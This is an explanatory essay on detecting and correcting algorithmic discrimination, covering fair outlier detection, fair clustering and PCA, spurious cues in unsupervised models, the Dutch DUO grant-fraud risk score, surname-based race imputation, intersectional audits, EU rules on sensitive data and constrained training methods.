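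The researchers tested FairOD on two artificial datasets and four real ones, including credit records and tweets, in which the majority was four times the size of the minority. On average, its score for flagging both groups at equal rates was nine times that of the ordinary autoencoder and five times that of the nearest competing method. It detected outliers about as well as the ordinary autoencoder did. The researchers could check its accuracy only because the test data had labels, such as whether a borrower had fallen behind on payments, which they had kept from the detector, and an organisation without such labels could not run this check.

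Shekhar and colleagues prove that if a detector flags every group at the same rate and does better than chance, then in at least one group the share of guilty people must be higher among those flagged than in the group as a whole. A useful detector should achieve this, but it means the flagged cases are not a fair sample for estimating how common wrongdoing is in each group.

The ranking penalty depends on a strong assumption. If the original detector ranks one group's members badly, FairOD preserves the bad ranking. Xiao, Tang and Fan (2025), in *Fairness-aware Anomaly Detection via Fair Projection*, make this criticism and ask what any such method can guarantee. They consider detectors trained only on normal records, and split a group's flag rate into two parts:

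P(flagged) = P(flagged | normal) × P(normal) + P(flagged | anomalous) × P(anomalous)

When an anomaly detector is trained only on normal records, the training data contain information about how it treats normal records but none about how it treats anomalous ones. Suppose a detector flags 1% of normal records in both groups, so it is fair on the data it has seen. If a tenth of each group's future records are anomalous, and the detector catches 90% of them in group A but only 40% in group B, the overall flag rates will be 9.9% and 4.9%. Xiao and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no such detector can guarantee either demographic parity or equal opportunity, except by flagging everyone or no one. Only equal false positive rates remain possible, and they depend on someone having established that the training records are normal, which is a kind of label.

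This result concerns guarantees about future cases. An auditor can still compare flag rates among people whom the detector has already scored.

To get a stronger guarantee, Xiao and colleagues assume that normal records contain enough information to recognise anomalies, and that a detector's unfairness on unseen anomalies is at most a small multiple of its unfairness on the training data. They argue that anomalies often develop gradually from normal cases, as when a valve slowly blocks or a bearing deforms. This argument is more convincing for machines than for people, since fraudsters may deliberately imitate honest customers, and may do so differently in different groups. The researchers' method, FairAD, maps the normal records of every group onto the same compact cloud of points and scores new records by their distance from its centre. On real datasets, they report a better balance of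 accuracy and fairness than earlier methods. This supports the assumptions for those datasets but can't establish them for unlabelled data elsewhere.

### Four kinds of flawed data

Unequal flags can have causes other than a minority's small size. In *Outlier Detection Bias Busted*, Ding, Xi and Akoglu (2024) created artificial data in which they knew who was risky. They began with two groups of 1,000 people and made 5% or 10% of each group risky. Some features indicated risk, some indicated only group membership, and some were irrelevant. They then damaged group B's data in one of four ways: removing some of its records, removing records only from its risky members, adding noise to its measurements, or giving some of its members a false group label and altering their features to match.

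The study compared four detectors: local outlier factor, isolation forest, an ordinary autoencoder and FairOD. Local outlier factor compares the density of data around a record with the density around its neighbours. Isolation forest counts how many random cuts through the data it takes to separate a record from the rest. The table summarises the results when the risky people resembled one another, as members of a fraud ring might.

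| Change to group B's records | Local outlier factor | Isolation forest | Autoencoder | FairOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer people | More false flags in A | Many more false flags in B | More false flags in B | Little effect |
| Fewer risky people | Flags less precise in B | Flags less precise in B | Flags less precise in B | Flags less precise in B |
| Noisier measurements | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect |
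| Disguised membership | Many more false flags in B | Slightly more false flags in B | More false flags in B | More false flags in B |

In the first row, two standard detectors make opposite mistakes with the same data. When group B has fewer records, its members are further apart. Isolation forest can separate them with fewer cuts, so it flags too many of them. Local outlier factor compares B's risky members with neighbours who are also spread out, so the risky members no longer stand out and the detector flags more people in A instead. An organisation that doesn't know what is wrong with its data therefore can't tell which detector would be fairer or which group is at risk.

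The results also depended on the kind of outlier. When the risky people did not resemble one another, noisy measurements harmed group B under all four detectors. But raising all of B's values on the risk features by the same amount had no effect if other features clearly separated the groups. In the earlier example, such a difference in averages caused the whole problem because the detector measured everyone's distance from a single centre close to the majority's average.

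Ding and colleagues conclude that biased data are not the only source of unfairness. Some groups are naturally more varied than others, and a detector may respond to this difference as it does to noise or missing records. They note that labels tainted by past prejudice are not a problem here, because these detectors don't train on labels. However, their data were artificial, so the experiments show what can go wrong but not how often.

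### Groups found in the data

Clustering groups similar people together, which may be harmless until someone treats the clusters differently. In *Whither Fair Clustering?*, Deepak P (2020) imagines a government job that attracts too many applications to read individually. The employer sorts them into hundreds of clusters, has someone read one typical application from each, and applies the verdict, such as "shortlist" or "reject", to the whole cluster. If some clusters contain mostly men and others mostly women, stereotypes about the typical applicant can influence decisions about many people of one sex.

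*Fair Clustering Through Fairlets*, by Chierichetti, Kumar and colleagues (2018), was an early attempt to prevent this. Its measure of fairness is balance. For a cluster with R members of one group and B of the other,

balance = the smaller of R/B and B/R

so a cluster with equal numbers has a balance of 1 and a cluster with only one group has a balance of 0. The balance of a whole clustering is that of its least balanced cluster. Hiding the protected attribute does not ensure balance, since the other features may separate the groups anyway. The algorithm has to use the attribute to mix them.

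It does so with fairlets, which are the smallest sets of people that have the required balance. If there are equal numbers of men and women and the aim is perfect balance, each fairlet is one man and one woman. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Pair each man with a woman so that the greatest distance within any pair is as small as possible.
2. Choose one person from each pair to represent it.
3. Cluster the representatives with an ordinary algorithm.
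4. Put each remaining person in the same cluster as their representative.

Every cluster then contains equal numbers of men and women. Chierichetti and colleagues prove that this method keeps the greatest distance between anyone and their cluster's centre to at most three times the smallest possible for balanced clusters, when the aim is to minimise that distance. Other ratios require larger fairlets, and finding the best ones can be computationally intractable, so the researchers provide approximate methods.

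Balanced clusters can still be poor descriptions of the people in them. Suppose two men score 1 and 2 on a test and two women score 9 and 10. An ordinary clustering algorithm would put the men in one cluster and the women in the other. The fairlet method pairs 1 with 9 and 2 with 10, because the alternative would leave a pair 9 points apart. If an employer reads only the application of the man who scored 1 and rejects his cluster, the woman who scored 9 is rejected too. Deepak P notes that this kind of harm falls on people who have nobody similar in the other group.

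### Is balance the right aim?

Balancing every cluster is useful when nobody knows how an organisation will use the clusters. If each cluster has the same mix of groups as the whole population, any combination of clusters does too, so an employer's shortlist will be balanced whichever clusters it chooses.

When it is known how the clusters will be used, requiring balance in every cluster may be stricter than necessary. Suppose 50 men and 50 women apply for a job, and an algorithm sorts them into a cluster of 30 men, a cluster of 30 women and a mixed cluster with 20 of each. An employer who shortlists the first two clusters has a balanced shortlist, although neither cluster is balanced. Deepak P calls balancing hundreds of clusters in such a case "a needlessly constrained problem". *Fair Labeled Clustering* (Esmaeili and Dickerson, 2022) proposes balancing the outcomes instead, for example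 among everyone shortlisted or everyone shown an advertisement for a good offer. The paper proves that, once the cluster centres and the outcome for each are fixed, a computer can efficiently find the best assignment of people to clusters that balances the outcomes, if there are only a few possible outcomes. The corresponding problem of balancing every cluster is computationally intractable in general.

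In *Fair Clustering*, Dickerson, Esmaeili and colleagues (2024) show that balancing groups within clusters can leave everyone worse off. If clusters represent school catchment areas and the groups live in different parts of a city, balancing every school may send most children on long journeys. The usual measure of clustering cost also doesn't distinguish between two solutions with the same total cost when one burdens the first group and the other burdens the second. In one simple layout, the researchers prove that weighing the benefit of mixed schools against the travel gives each group an average benefit at least 1.5 times what two standard fairness rules can achieve.

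They also give an example in which fair clustering causes unfair outlier detection. Analysts sometimes flag people who are far from the centre of their cluster. To balance a cluster, an algorithm may assign members of one group to a distant centre, and the analyst may then flag them as anomalies even though nothing about them is unusual. The analyst could avoid this by using an ordinary clustering for outlier detection, but would have to know that an earlier step had reassigned people to balance the clusters.

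Discrimination is hard to see in clustering partly because clustering has no correct answer. Dickerson and colleagues quote the computer scientist Shai Ben-David, who wrote that clustering "does not have a well defined ground truth". A bank can eventually find out whether a borrower repaid, but not which cluster the borrower truly belonged to. Balance gives researchers something definite to measure, which may partly explain why they still use it. *Fast and effective algorithms for fair clustering at scale* (2026) extends it to several protected attributes at once.

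### Descriptions that fit one group better

Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces many measurements with a few combinations of them that preserve as much of the variation as possible. Researchers often use it to simplify data before further analysis. They can also use the combinations to rebuild approximate versions of the original measurements. The reconstruction error is the squared difference between the original and rebuilt values.

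In *The Price of Fair PCA*, Samadi, Tantipongpipat and colleagues (2018) found that PCA's reconstruction error can be larger for some groups than for others. In a well-known collection of photographs, PCA reconstructed women's faces less accurately than men's. The collection contained more men, but the difference remained when the researchers sampled men and women with equal probability, so collecting more pictures of women would not have been enough to remove it.

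Suppose two equally large groups have the same average income and the same average debt. Members of group A differ only in income, with a variance of 9, while members of group B differ only in debt, with a variance of 4. If PCA can keep only one number per person, it keeps income, because income varies more in the combined data. This describes everyone in A perfectly but gives everyone in B the same description, with an average squared error of 4.

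Minimising the larger of the two groups' errors may seem the natural solution, but some groups are harder to summarise than others whatever the method. Reducing accuracy for the easier group would not necessarily help the harder one. Samadi and colleagues therefore measure each group against what would be possible if PCA served that group alone:

loss = the group's average error − the lowest average error possible for that group

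Their fair PCA minimises the larger of the two losses, and they prove that the losses are equal at the best solution. In the example, one number could describe either group perfectly on its own, so the losses under ordinary PCA are 0 for A and 4 for B. Fair PCA keeps a mixture of income and debt that gives both groups a loss of about 2.8. This is fairer by the chosen measure, but it raises the average error across everyone from 2 to about 2.8.

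Finding the best mixture is harder than running ordinary PCA. Samadi and colleagues' algorithm can always match the best fair result for a given number of combinations, but it may need one extra combination. The loss of accuracy depends on the data. In one simulation in *Fairness-Regularized Principal Component Analysis* (2026), the loss was about 5.7% of the variation that ordinary PCA captures.

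Olfat and Aswani instead call a summary fair if nobody can infer a person's protected attribute from it. If no classifier of a certain type can distinguish the groups using the summary, then no classifier of that type can produce very different rates of favourable decisions for them. This guarantee covers any later use by such classifiers and requires no labels. But because it limits differences in decision rates, it may, like demographic parity, remove real differences that matter to the decision. Samadi and colleagues want to preserve as much information about each group as possible, even if the summary reveals who belongs to which, so a summary can meet one definition and fail the other.

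In both cases, the auditor can measure the problem without labels, because the original data serve as the correct answer. The auditor still does not know whether the lost detail matters. It would matter if, for example, the next step were outlier detection with an autoencoder, which flags people as suspicious when their reconstruction error is high.

### Right for the wrong reasons

An unsupervised model may also represent people accurately on average while relying on irrelevant details. Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* recounts how the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse was responding to unintended changes in its handler's posture and expression.

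Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, studied PubMedCLIP, a model that had learned to represent medical images without diagnostic labels. They used its representations to train a classifier for COVID-19 on 2,597 older chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 535 from a collection on GitHub. The classifier's accuracy was 88.6%, averaged over people with and without the disease. It classified every NIH image correctly, but on the GitHub images its accuracy was 75.2% and its false positive rate was 40%.

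To find out why, the researchers used a method that shows which parts of two images make a model treat them as similar. PubMedCLIP correctly matched X-rays of COVID-19 patients with each other, but it did so partly for the wrong reason, using the text printed on them. Relying on text made it hard to separate people with COVID-19 from people without it in the GitHub collection, which explains the false positives.

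Similar problems appeared in general image models. One model, CLIP, recognised garbage trucks partly by a logo in the corner of the picture. Adding the logo to every image reduced its accuracy at telling types of truck apart from 85.0% to 80.5%. Two other models represented pictures of fish mainly by the people holding them. On pictures that all contained people, accuracy at identifying the fish fell from 82.2% to 78.6% for one model and from 83.1% to 75.6% for the other. A supervised model generally had steadier results. The training methods contributed to the problem as well as the data, since different methods led to different wrong cues. CLIP, for example, learns by matching images with captions, so text within an image is especially useful to it.

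Outlier detectors have the same weakness. Kauffmann and colleagues tested a simple defect detector that missed 4% of defective products. After they switched to a better method of resizing the images, it missed 26%, because it had relied on fine visual noise that the new method removed. An earlier study, *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020), found that every detector it examined relied on wrong cues in at least some cases, although combining several detectors reduced the problem.

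These experiments demonstrate a mechanism that could cause discrimination against a protected group, for instance if hospitals serving different communities marked their scans differently. None of them measured such discrimination. A flaw in a general-purpose model can also spread to every application built on it, and language models begin with comparable pretraining. Kauffmann and colleagues identified the wrong cues without needing diagnoses or information about sources, so explanation methods give auditors some help when labels are missing. But someone still has to judge whether the highlighted features are relevant, which is much easier for a printed label on an X-ray than for a subtle pattern in someone's spending.

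### Is the problem peculiar to unsupervised learning?

Even without labels, an auditor can see some signs of possible discrimination in unsupervised methods. When group membership is known, flag rates, the make-up of clusters and reconstruction errors are all easy to compare between groups. A flag rate of 50% in one group and 4.5% in another is reason enough to investigate, but the auditor needs labels to establish whether the difference reflects real risk.

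Supervised models can hide discrimination just as well. With the St George's program and the hospital algorithm, the labels made discrimination harder to see because they produced reassuring figures. An organisation with no labels at least knows that it hasn't measured its errors. Detecting discrimination therefore depends on having a trustworthy record of the outcome, which is always missing from unsupervised training.

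With either kind of method, an organisation can check for discrimination by investigating a random sample of people, whether or not the model flagged them, as the IRS does with some of its audits. But this may reveal little about rare outcomes in small groups. In the example with 2% guilt, the minority of 50 people contains about one guilty person. Investigating all 50 would show that the detector flags far too many innocent people, but one case is not enough to estimate how often it catches the guilty.

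Auditors can often sensibly concentrate on the final decision, since it may have recorded outcomes even if the earlier steps do not, and clusters and summaries arguably do no harm until someone acts on them. In the X-ray study, for example, the diagnostic labels exposed the 40% false positive rate. But the researchers also had to separate the results by source and return to the unsupervised model to find the cause. An organisation that buys a ready-made model may be unable to do that.

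A summary of data may also cause harm apart from its later use. Samadi and colleagues use researcher Kate Crawford's distinction between harms of allocation, in which people lose opportunities or resources, and harms of representation, which concern how a system portrays people. They argue that if a standard summary describes men better than women, or White people better than minorities, people may reasonably find it unacceptable even before anyone uses it to make a decision.

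## Can discrimination be found without data on group membership?

Many organisations have no record of which groups people belong to, and privacy law may stop them from creating one. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the collection of sensitive data such as ethnicity, religion and health, though not age or sex. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) explains that US lenders generally may not ask applicants about race, except for mortgages, where the law requires them to.

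Researchers have tried to detect discrimination without data on group membership. A case from the Netherlands allows an unusually good test of one method, because the national statistics office later supplied the missing data.

### The Dutch student grants

Some Dutch students qualified for a grant because they lived away from their parents. From 2012 to 2023, the student finance agency DUO checked whether they really did, and it used a risk score to help decide whom to investigate. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, give the formula:

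risk score = education factor × (points for age and distance + adjustment)

The education factor was 1.2 for basic vocational courses, 1.1 for more advanced ones, 1.0 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university. Students generally got more points if they were younger or lived closer to their parents. The adjustment depended on discrepancies in a student's recorded age and how long they had lived away from home. A score of 60 or more meant "high risk".

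For example, a 21-year-old who lived three kilometres from their parents started with 65 points. With no adjustment, the student would have a high-risk score of 78 on a basic vocational course, but only 52 at university. DUO's staff could investigate anyone, but they mostly investigated students with higher scores.

The profile was a set of fixed rules and did not use machine learning or any information about ethnicity. It still led to unequal treatment of students with a non-European migration background (those born outside Europe or with at least one parent born there). This went unnoticed for more than ten years, during which DUO scored over 350,000 students. In 2024 the education minister apologised for indirect discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate impact, and announced €61 million in compensation.

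### Clusters in place of groups

Holstege and colleagues wanted to know whether an auditor could have found the problem without data on migration background. They adapted a clustering method that looks for groups of people whom a system treats differently:

1. Put all the students in one cluster.
2. Choose the cluster in which the risk ratings vary most.
3. Split it into two clusters of students with similar education, age and distance from their parents.
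4. Keep the split if both new clusters are large enough, then repeat until no more splits are possible.

The researchers used 80% of the records to find the clusters and the other 20% to test whether the share of high-risk students in each cluster differed from the share among everyone else.

For 2014, the method found three clusters among 214,599 students. All the differences were statistically significant.

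| Typical students in the cluster | Number of students | High-risk | Estimated non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
| At university, living far from parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| In higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| In vocational education, living near parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

The last column comes from Statistics Netherlands, which gave DUO the number of students with a non-European background for each combination of education, age and distance. The clustering did not use this information, but the cluster with the most high-risk students also had the largest share of students with a non-European background. The 2019 data gave two clusters with a similar pattern. In one, 17% of students were high-risk and an estimated 14% had a non-European background. In the other, the figures were 46% and 36%.

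The match is less impressive than it looks, because the clusters were based on the same three characteristics as the risk score and so largely reproduced DUO's own rules. Anyone who read the points table could have predicted that vocational students living near their parents would get high scores. The auditor also needed official statistics to know that many of these students had a non-European background. The tool would be more useful for a model with hundreds of inputs, where nobody could work out from the formula which people it disadvantages.

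A gap between clusters is also different from a gap between ethnic groups. If background made no further difference within each cluster, the figures in the table would imply that about 28% of students with a non-European background were high-risk, compared with 18% of other students. This 10-point gap is much smaller than the 47-point gap between the highest and lowest clusters. The real gap between ethnic groups could be larger or smaller, because the researchers had no data on individual students' backgrounds.

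Holstege and colleagues say that their tool cannot establish illegal discrimination by itself. European law allows indirect discrimination if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means, and deciding whether it does requires human judgement. The researchers also had true outcomes for only the 3,179 students whose cases DUO had reviewed manually, so they could not compare error rates across the whole population and tested for demographic parity instead.

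### False discoveries

A method that searches for unequal treatment will find some by chance. To measure this problem, Holstege and colleagues simulated data on 1,000 people in which no group was worse off than any other. When they tested for differences in the same data they had used to form the clusters, they still found substantial gaps. The gaps disappeared in new data, which is why they kept 20% of the student records for testing.

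Testing many clusters also raises the risk of a false alarm. If each of five independent tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, is to divide the permitted error rate by the number of tests. Allowing 1% for each of the five tests brings the total back to about 5%. But this stricter standard makes real discrimination harder to detect, especially with small groups or many clusters.

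Even a real difference between clusters may not indicate bias. In another simulation, the true outcome was unrelated to people's characteristics, but a model fitted to the data still gave different predictions for different clusters. A standard test often reported this as bias. The researchers suggest comparing the observed gap with the gaps that appear after randomly shuffling the outcomes. This avoids the false alarm, but it requires outcome data, which DUO had for few students.

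### Guessing from names and addresses

Clustering can identify people who are treated differently, but not their ethnicity. US auditors often estimate race from surnames and addresses instead, as the researchers who studied tax audits did. The standard method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It gives each group a weight,

weight = share of people with the surname who belong to the group × share of the group who live in the area

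and divides by the sum of the weights to get a probability.

Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname are Hispanic and 40% are White. One of them lives in an area that is home to one in 10,000 of all Hispanic people and four in 10,000 of all White people. Multiplying the surname and area figures gives a weight of 0.6 × 1 for Hispanic and 0.4 × 4 for White, so the estimated chance that this person is Hispanic is 0.6/2.2, or 27%. An auditor who puts everyone in their most likely group would count all the Hispanic people with that surname in the area as White.

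The method has an overall error rate of 15.1% on Florida voter data and often mistakes members of minorities in affluent areas for White people, according to *STRATA* (2025). Census data contribute to the errors. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) points out that the census undercounts minorities and that its surname files omit many of their rarer names.

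Marriage also causes errors. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (Dasanaike, 2026) tests a version of the method that also uses first names, comparing its predictions with the race that voters in six US states had reported.

| Self-reported race | Women classified correctly | Men classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 55.2% | 64.8% |
| Hispanic | 79.0% | 85.8% |
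| Black | 77.8% | 76.0% |
| White | 90.6% | 91.9% |

Many of the errors for Asian and Hispanic women occurred because they had taken the surname of a husband of another race. Dasanaike looked at women in North Carolina who had changed their surname and lived with a man of another race who shared their new surname. The method correctly classified 10.9% of these Hispanic women using their current surname and 50.6% using their previous one. The figures for Asian women were 13.5% and 40.1%.

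These errors would matter less if they were random, but women who marry into another group may differ from other women in their own group. Dasanaike found that they differed politically, and that a common method for correcting estimates nearly doubled the estimated gap in party support between Asian men and women. An audit of whether a lender treated Asian women fairly could go wrong in the same way if women who changed their names also differed in income or credit history.

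Errors in classification usually make a disparity look smaller. Suppose an insurer charges White customers $1,000 on average and Black customers $1,200. Among the customers an auditor classifies as Black, 80% are Black and 20% are White. Among those classified as White, 90% are White and 10% are Black. If the errors are unrelated to price, the averages for the two classified groups are $1,160 and $1,020, so the auditor finds a gap of $140 instead of $200.

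But the errors are often related to price. If the Black customers whom the auditor mistakes for White live mainly in affluent areas with cheap insurance, the remaining Black customers will pay more than the average for all Black customers, and the measured gap can be too large. Xin and colleagues compared audits based on estimated and self-reported race, using North Carolina voter records and average car insurance premiums by ZIP code. They found that using estimated race could make a disparity look either smaller or larger. *STRATA* cites a study of small-business lending in which such errors biased the measured gap in loan approvals by up to 43%.

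These problems have led to disputes about enforcement. In 2013, US regulators relied on estimated race in a case against Ally Bank over car loans, and critics questioned whether guesses could support an action with such serious consequences. One response is to use each person's probability of belonging to each group instead of assigning them to one. This can avoid some bias, but Dasanaike found that errors can remain. According to Xin and colleagues, Kallus and co-authors showed that proxy data can generally establish only a range for the size of a disparity. A wide range may still be useful if every value in it indicates a disparity in the same direction.

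The method is also hard to use outside the United States. *ℓBISG* (2026) notes that few settings have the necessary table of surnames by race and proposes using lists of names for each group instead.

### Searching for the widest gap

Another approach makes no assumptions about which groups matter. As described earlier, PCA can summarise some groups less accurately than others. In *Identifying Representational Biases in Datasets Using PCA*, KM and Jain (2026) look for the two groups with the largest difference in loss. A group's loss is the extra error that comes from sharing a summary with everyone else.

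Checking every possible split is infeasible because 2,000 people can be divided into two groups in more than 10⁶⁰⁰ ways. KM and Jain describe the problem as NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm is guaranteed to solve every large case in a practical amount of time. Their method therefore starts with two small random groups and adds the remaining people one at a time. It then moves individuals between the groups whenever this widens the gap, and stops when no single move would widen it further or after a set number of rounds.

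KM and Jain tested the method on 2,000 student records with 36 variables. It divided the students into groups of 1,258 and 742, with average losses of 0.06 and 5.46. Daytime or evening attendance and the course taken contributed most to the difference. Gender contributed less, and nationality contributed almost nothing. They conclude that an audit limited to the usual protected attributes might miss much of the inequality in a dataset. Evening attendance, for instance, may indicate that a student has a job.

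However, it is hard to say who the disadvantaged students are. Dividing the students by attendance time alone gave a gap of only 1.14, compared with 5.40 for the split the search found. The groups also depended on the random starting point. The typical overlap between groups from different runs, out of 30, was 0.55, measured as the number of students in both groups divided by the number in either. For two groups of equal size, this means about 71% of the members are the same. On two other datasets, a different search method found a slightly larger gap.

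KM and Jain did not test the gap on separate records, so it is unclear how much of it arose because the search was designed to find a large one. They also used outcomes to prepare the data, replacing each category, such as a course, with its students' graduation rate. The method is better suited to suggesting which characteristics to investigate than to showing that anyone has suffered discrimination.

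### Combinations of attributes

An organisation that holds data on protected attributes may still miss discrimination if it checks them one at a time. Suppose a detector examines 25 Black men, 25 Black women, 25 White men and 25 White women, and flags ten of the Black men, ten of the White women and nobody else. It has flagged 20% of men, 20% of women, 20% of Black people and 20% of White people, so it appears to treat both sexes and both races equally. But it has flagged 40% of Black men and no Black women. Discrimination against people with a particular combination of attributes is called intersectional.

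Davidson and Ravi (2025), in *Searching for Unfairness in Algorithms' Outputs*, developed a way to search for such combinations without specifying them in advance. They tested it on an outlier detector that Davidson had helped to design, which tries to remove information about each attribute separately. They used 50,000 photographs of celebrities annotated with 40 attributes, such as race, sex and hair colour. They considered a group unfairly treated if its balance between outliers and other people was more than 20% from the ideal.

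The detector appeared fair for each attribute separately, but it treated more combinations unfairly than an ordinary detector did.

| Combinations tested | Unfair with the ordinary detector | Unfair with the "fair" detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1,560 pairs of attributes | 39% | 48% |
| 59,280 sets of three | 49% | 64% |

Some of the largest imbalances involved Black, Asian and Hispanic men. The detectors differed more when the researchers assumed that investigators would spend more time on the most unusual cases. The share of unfair pairs then rose from 37% to 59%, and the share of unfair sets of three from 53% to 78%.

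These percentages do not measure illegal discrimination, because many of the annotations, such as glasses or bushy eyebrows, are not protected attributes. The 20% rule also doesn't allow for chance. If a group should have ten members among the outliers on average, random variation will make the actual number differ from ten by more than 20% about 43% of the time. Chance affects both detectors, though, so it does not obviously explain why the fair one did worse. The study is good evidence that fairness for single attributes doesn't guarantee fairness for combinations, but one detector and one set of photographs can't show how often a fairness method makes outcomes for combinations less fair.

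Searching every combination soon becomes impractical. The search for sets of three took 16 hours, and 40 yes-or-no attributes can form over a trillion combinations. Davidson and Ravi prove that the search is NP-hard for groups defined by "or", such as people who are Hispanic or female. They suspect the same is true of groups defined by "and", such as Hispanic women, which is the kind they searched for in their experiments. They see this difficulty as an advantage, because a developer could not easily design an unfair system that passes the test. But an auditor with many attributes may also be unable to confirm that no combination faces discrimination.

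### Should organisations collect sensitive data?

The weaknesses of these methods are the main argument for collecting protected attributes. Clustering and PCA may pick out people who are worse off, but an auditor still has to find out who they are. Guesses based on names are least reliable for some of the people an audit is meant to protect. With accurate records of ethnicity, DUO could have compared its risk scores between groups in the first year.

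EU law now reflects part of this argument. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, describes detecting and correcting bias as a substantial public interest. The original act allowed only providers of high-risk AI systems, meaning the organisations that develop or supply them, to use sensitive data for this purpose. The amendments, which took effect on 27 July 2026 according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, extended the exception to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems.

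The organisation must show that using sensitive data is strictly necessary and meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough.
- Technical measures limit reuse and protect people's identities.
- Only authorised staff have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives or accesses the data.
- The organisation deletes the data after correcting the bias, or at the end of the retention period if that comes sooner.
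- Its records explain why it needed the data.

The wider exception is a permission and, by the regulation's explicit wording, creates no duty to look for bias. It also applies only to AI systems and models, so an agency with a handwritten points table like DUO's might need another legal basis. The ban on sharing data seems to make it hard for an outside auditor to examine individual records.

The privacy objection is that the exception could become a routine excuse for collecting information that the law normally protects. A file of people's ethnicity or health could leak, or someone could use it to discriminate directly. In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities, the EDPB and EDPS, supported extending the exception but recommended limiting it to cases where the risk from bias was "sufficiently serious". Abreu Advogados' *Opinion on the proposed Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*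 explains that the authorities wanted narrow limits to prevent abuse. Inside Privacy's *European Data Protection Authorities Issue Joint Opinion* reports that they also asked for a test of strict necessity, where the proposal had required only necessity. The final law includes the stricter test. It limits the wider exception to biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, though it does not use the phrase "sufficiently serious".

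Some compromises keep sensitive data away from the organisation that makes the decisions. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024) describes one such method for LinkedIn, based on BISG, and acknowledges that the method's estimates of disparities can be biased. The Dutch arrangement avoided guessing because Statistics Netherlands already held data on people's origins. It gave DUO only totals, rounded to the nearest ten, and withheld figures for groups of fewer than ten people. This protects privacy well and still revealed a large disparity among hundreds of thousands of students. It would work less well for a small employer or for rare combinations of attributes, where most groups might be too small to report.

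## Must fairness be written into the model as a constraint?

The computer scientists Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth argue that when an organisation finds a gap between groups, it should define its fairness goal mathematically and build that definition into the model. They made this case to general readers in their 2019 book, *The Ethical Algorithm*. In *Ethical Algorithm Design* (2020), a summary of the book, they write that a trained model "cannot be expected to satisfy any property that you didn't explicitly ask for".

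They argue that because training only minimises error, it will produce a slightly more accurate model rather than a much fairer one. Kearns told Akst in an interview for the University of Pennsylvania's *Gazette* that the fix is to state the fairness goal as precisely as the accuracy goal, so that training maximises accuracy, but not if that causes too much racial disparity. At a Brookings (2020) event, Aaron Roth said that a malicious engineer would in some ways be an easier problem, because regulators already know how to deal with malfeasance.

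Small groups are especially at risk because they contribute little to the total error. Suppose an employer tests 900 applicants from group A and 100 from group B. In A, only those who score above 60 would do well in the job. In B, where fewer people could afford coaching, the threshold is 50. A fifth of each group scores between 50 and 60. With a single cut-off of 60, the employer wrongly rejects 20 people from B. With a cut-off of 50, it wrongly accepts 180 people from A. Training a model to minimize total error therefore produces a cut-off of 60, and all the errors affect applicants from B.

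Kearns and Roth warn that hiding group membership can make this worse, because one model then has to fit two different populations. In the earlier college admissions example, a model that knew each applicant's group would avoid these errors without any fairness constraint.

Kearns and Roth compare fairness with privacy. A model can memorise its training records so well that outsiders can recover them, and like unfairness, this can happen without anyone asking for it. Researchers responded with differential privacy, a definition that requires that nobody can use a result to tell much better than by guessing whether a particular person's data went into it. Companies and governments now use it widely. Kearns and Roth hope for similar progress on fairness but expect it to be messier, because some reasonable definitions of fairness conflict.

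Their argument does not imply that every unconstrained model is unfair. Li and colleagues' exploration-based hiring model had no diversity target, yet it chose far more Black and Hispanic applicants than recruiters did. An organisation may get a fair result without a fairness constraint, but it can't rely on getting one.

### Reweighting the data

A constraint can enter through the training data, the training itself or the final decision. Kamiran and Calders (2012) change the data by giving some records more weight than others. The documentation of Holistic AI, a software library, gives the weight for each combination of group and label as

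weight = expected share of the records / actual share of the records

where the expected share is what the combination would have if group and label were unrelated.

In the loan example from the first section, half of the 200 applicants belonged to group B and half of all applicants would repay. If repayment were unrelated to group, repayers in group B would make up 25% of the records. They make up 20%, so each gets a weight of 1.25. Defaulters in group B make up 30%, so each gets a weight of 0.83. In group A, repayers get 0.83 and defaulters get 1.25. After weighting, half of each group repays.

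Reweighting the training data is simple and works with any training software that accepts weights. But it only balances the groups' labels overall and doesn't limit the gap between groups in the model's decisions. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) reports tests in which reweighting often left a substantial gap.

### Constraining the training

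Agarwal and colleagues put the limit into the training itself. For demographic parity, they look for the model that will

minimise error, subject to |approval rate in each group − overall approval rate| ≤ ε

where ε is the largest difference the organisation will accept. One group can be above the overall rate while another is below it, so, as *BiMi Sheets* (2025) points out, the gap between two groups can be up to twice ε. An organisation that sets ε to five percentage points may end up with a gap of ten.

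Ordinary training software can't handle such a condition directly. The method therefore turns it into a series of ordinary training problems, which is why the researchers call it a reduction:

1. Train a model in the usual way.
2. Compare each group's approval rate with the overall rate.
3. If a group has too few approvals, lower the cost of approving its members. If it has too many, raise the cost.
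4. Train again with the new costs, and repeat until further changes make almost no difference.

Agarwal and colleagues describe this as a game between two players. One chooses models to make the following sum as small as possible, and the other sets the prices, which can't be negative, to make it as large as possible:

error + sum of [price × (difference from the overall rate − ε)]

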